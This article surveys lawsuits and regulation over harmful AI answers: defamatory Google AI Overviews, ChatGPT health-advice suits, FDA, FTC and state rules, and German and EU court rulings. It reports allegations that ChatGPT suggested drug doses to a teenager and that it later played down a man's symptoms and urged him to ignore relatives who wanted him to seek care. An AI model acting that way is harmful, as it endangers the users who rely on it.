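People who say an AI made false statements about them have sued sooner than patients, partly because defamation law already covered such statements. In March 2025 the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI Overview. PPC Land reports that customers had canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices, though no one had. According to the Daily Journal piece, the company claims that the accusation appeared nowhere else on the internet, including on the cited pages.

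An anonymous survivor of Jeffrey Epstein's abuse has sued Google, alleging that AI Mode displayed victims' names and contact details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. The details came from files that the US Justice Department had published, so Google can argue more plausibly than in the Wolf River case that somebody else provided the information.

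In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck go ahead with a defamation claim over Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. She saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this early stage on ordinary defamation rules and left the novel questions for later (Claims Journal, 2026).

### Publishers of bad health advice

Even if a court rules that an Overview is Google's own speech, a patient who followed it still needs a legal ground for the claim, and older cases about print are discouraging. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten poisonous mushrooms, needed liver transplants and sued the publisher. The court held that product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

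The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court ruled that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

Claimants against AI companies have reasons to expect a better result. The publisher of the mushroom book hadn't written it, while the company that runs a chatbot chooses the model, trains it, sets its instructions, and can test its answers before and after release. Their lawyers therefore describe the chatbot as a badly designed product instead of a bad piece of writing.

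AI companies have argued that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The mother of a teenager who had killed himself sued Google and the startup Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to accept that argument at an early stage of the case. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), the judge found that the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits, so higher courts may not review the question in those cases.

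A patient also has to prove what the answer said and that it caused the injury. This is harder for anyone who can't retrieve the text, like the man with bromide poisoning.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice

The health cases that come closest to testing these ideas are three suits against OpenAI in 2026 over ChatGPT, a standalone chatbot. The table gives the claimants' accounts.

| Claimant | Filed | Allegation |
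|---|---|---|
| Parents of Sam Nelson, California | May | ChatGPT recommended drugs and doses to a teenager who died of an overdose |
| Scott Winters, Florida | July | It discouraged him from seeking care before a blood clot in the lungs nearly killed him |
| Family of a woman in Seattle | October | It gave dangerous advice to a woman with epilepsy, who died after tapering off her medicine |

The Nelson family's lawyers claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. They also accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, because ChatGPT suggested doses and tailored its suggestions to the effects Sam wanted. Besides seeking money, they have asked the court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent experts have reviewed its safety, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces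 Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*.

In Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". The version's withdrawal matters to future users but doesn't answer a claim about Sam Nelson's use of it. The second point could be a defense, since someone who ignores a clear warning may bear part of the blame.

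Winters's suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, will test that defense most directly. He admits that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician. But according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, he alleges that it later dropped this advice, proposed specific drugs, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get help. If a court finds that later reassurance can cancel an earlier warning, a general notice like the one at the bottom of Google's Overviews won't protect a company much.

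*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) lists the Winters and Seattle cases and mentions a draft bill in Utah that would settle who is liable for AI errors in medical care. The options include the developer, the doctor and the healthcare organization, but only the developer is involved when a person searches at home.

These suits rely heavily on long, personal conversations. An Overview answers a single search with almost no information about the person, and there is no earlier warning for it to drop, so a charge of unlicensed practice fits it badly. AI Mode is closer to ChatGPT because people can hold long conversations with it too.

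### A lawsuit about AI Mode

The closest case about health and search began on 2 November 2026, when the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google. They filed in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The girl's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on her laptop, but she could still use Google Search and its AI features, according to The New Indian Express's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). Her parents say she had no history of mental illness. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports that she exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many about anxiety, depression and suicide. In March the school's monitoring software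 flagged a document she had written, and her parents intervened in time.

Google said it was reviewing the claims and takes them very seriously. It argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to bypass those safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that the safeguards were clearly insufficient because the girl could keep going back.

The case will probably depend on design, especially on whether Google should have left a conversational AI inside a search engine that schools can hardly switch off. It may not settle who is liable for a single wrong answer about a medicine. No court appears to have ruled on a claim by a patient injured by a search engine's health answer.

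### The line between information and a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The test in federal law is whether the maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the agency judges that intent largely from what the maker says about the product. A search engine that offers information on any subject normally doesn't meet this test. Google's advice to consult a professional therefore has a legal use as well as a medical one, because it supports the position that an Overview isn't meant to diagnose anyone.

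In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on two groups of software that it mostly doesn't regulate. The first is low-risk software for general wellness, such as sleep or fitness. The second is software that supports clinical decisions, which is exempt only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its advice. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said at the time that software that simply provides information doesn't need FDA regulation.

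The second exemption does not cover software that advises patients, which is a problem for products that interpret a person's own data. An Overview that lists normal ranges for liver tests provides information, but a chatbot that reads someone's results and tells them they don't have liver disease comes much closer to diagnosis, even with a disclaimer. Copilot Health has to avoid making diagnoses, a risk that hardly arises when the same person asks their question in Bing.

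An exemption from FDA rules mainly means that no federal agency checks a product's accuracy before people use it. It doesn't make the product's answers right or protect the company from a lawsuit.

### Consumer protection and posing as a clinician

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Section 230 gives little protection to a company that makes misleading claims about its own product. The FTC used this power against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 the company accepted an order to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

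That approach would suit AI Overviews better than arguing over individual answers. A regulator could ask Google for evidence to support its stated confidence in Overviews and its claim that it holds health sources to a higher standard. But cautious wording protects a company even if its answers are poor, since "AI responses may include mistakes" is true. No regulator appears to have brought such a case over health answers in search. State attorneys general have similar powers, and Iowa's sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of lying about the dangers ChatGPT poses to children.

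Several states have also passed laws against AI that poses as a clinician. Since January 2026, California has barred AI developers from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the software's replies, that suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice. Licensing boards enforce the rule. Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

These state laws target chatbots like the one in the Florida suit, which allegedly presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. An Overview never claims to be a doctor, and Google labels it as AI-written, though not always. A fluent medical answer at the top of a trusted search engine's results can mislead readers without any false title, and these laws don't cover that.

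### The Frankfurt ruling on a surgical procedure

The only known judgment about a health answer in an AI Overview comes from Germany. A group of surgeons asked the Frankfurt Regional Court to stop Google from repeating a summary about penis enlargement. The Overview said that surgeons sever the hidden part of the penis and move it outwards. In fact, they cut ligaments that hold the penis in place and leave the erectile tissue alone.

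The surgeons sued under competition law, arguing that the error would frighten off patients. The court refused the injunction on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land, the judges found that later bullet points in the same Overview explained the ligaments correctly, so an average reader would understand the operation from the whole text.

The court rejected the claim but accepted much of the reasoning behind it. It said that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses and that health information should meet particularly strict standards of accuracy and clarity. The judges doubted Google's argument that it couldn't control what the software wrote. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they left open whether the text counted as Google's own statement. PPC Land reads the ruling as leaning further against Google on this point.

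The assumption that people read to the end is weak, since an Overview can hide its later paragraphs behind a button. Some people who read a frightening sentence won't see a correction four lines below it. The ruling also concerned doctors who feared losing customers, and a patient who had turned down an operation because of the error would have needed a different claim.

### The Munich ruling on whose words they are

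On 28 May 2026 a Munich court, LG München I (2026), ruled that the AI Overviews in a case brought by two publishing companies were Google's own statements, answering a question that a Frankfurt court had left open. The companies had complained that the Overviews, shown for a search on one company's name and the German word for a scam, accused them of subscription traps and other dishonest practices. The software had confused them with unrelated firms. The court prohibited most of the statements, and each further breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

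Google argued that its search engine automatically displays other people's information, and that the company should have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. It also said that readers can see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. German courts do give search engines this protection for ordinary results, because the engines can't check the whole web and people can't use the web without them.

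The judges found neither reason convincing for Overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare an Overview with the handful of pages behind it, a check that researchers have automated in their audits. The software had answered "yes" to the question of a scam, arranged the accusations under its own headings and added advice on what to do. Above all, it had made connections that none of the linked pages contained. If Google weren't responsible for those, the companies would have nobody to sue, since no website had made the claims.

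The court also thought that a reader's ability to check the links doesn't excuse a false statement. It compared the Overview to a newspaper headline that people read without opening the paper, and observed that a summary everyone had to verify would lose much of the usefulness Google claims for it. This view of readers is more realistic than the Frankfurt court's.

For the same reason, the judges denied Google the exemption that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that only store other people's content. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google intended to appeal, so the ruling may not stand.

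If the Munich ruling stands, a patient in Germany could cite it to show that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. German law also allows claims for injury to health, but damages would require proof that Google was at least negligent and that the answer caused the harm. An order like the one in Munich would help future readers only a little, because it forbids particular statements and the software can make the same mistake in different words.

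### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also places duties on the largest online services, regardless of who wrote the text. The European Commission classed Google Search and Bing as very large online search engines in April 2023 because each had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, such companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including foreseeable harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

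The act defines a search engine as a service that returns results "in any format", which clearly covers a written summary. The judges in the Frankfurt case also treated the Overview as part of the search results, under a related EU law. Google might still dispute how much a wrong answer about one medicine endangers public health. But an annual assessment should catch cases where the Overview shows the same error to thousands of people or repeatedly leaves out warnings.

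The European Commission has already applied the Digital Services Act to generated answers. In March 2024 it asked Google Search and Bing, among other services, how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false information. Two months later it ordered Microsoft to supply more details about Bing, in an inquiry that focused on elections. It does not appear to have opened proceedings about health answers in Google's AI Overviews. Companies write their own risk assessments under the act, although outside auditors and the Commission can challenge them.

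The act lets users claim compensation for damage that a breach of these duties causes. A patient would have to show that a better assessment would have prevented the particular answer, and that would be very difficult.

### Software as a product in the EU

From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive may make it easier for patients to claim compensation. It counts software, including AI, as a product, even if people use it for free. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses, which would help people who no longer have a copy of the answer.

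According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. Google could argue that a wrong sentence about ibuprofen is information, like the advice about horseradish. A claimant would reply that the sentence is the output of defective software, and that software that regularly omits warnings about kidney disease has a design fault. Both readings are reasonable, and EU courts will probably have to choose between them.
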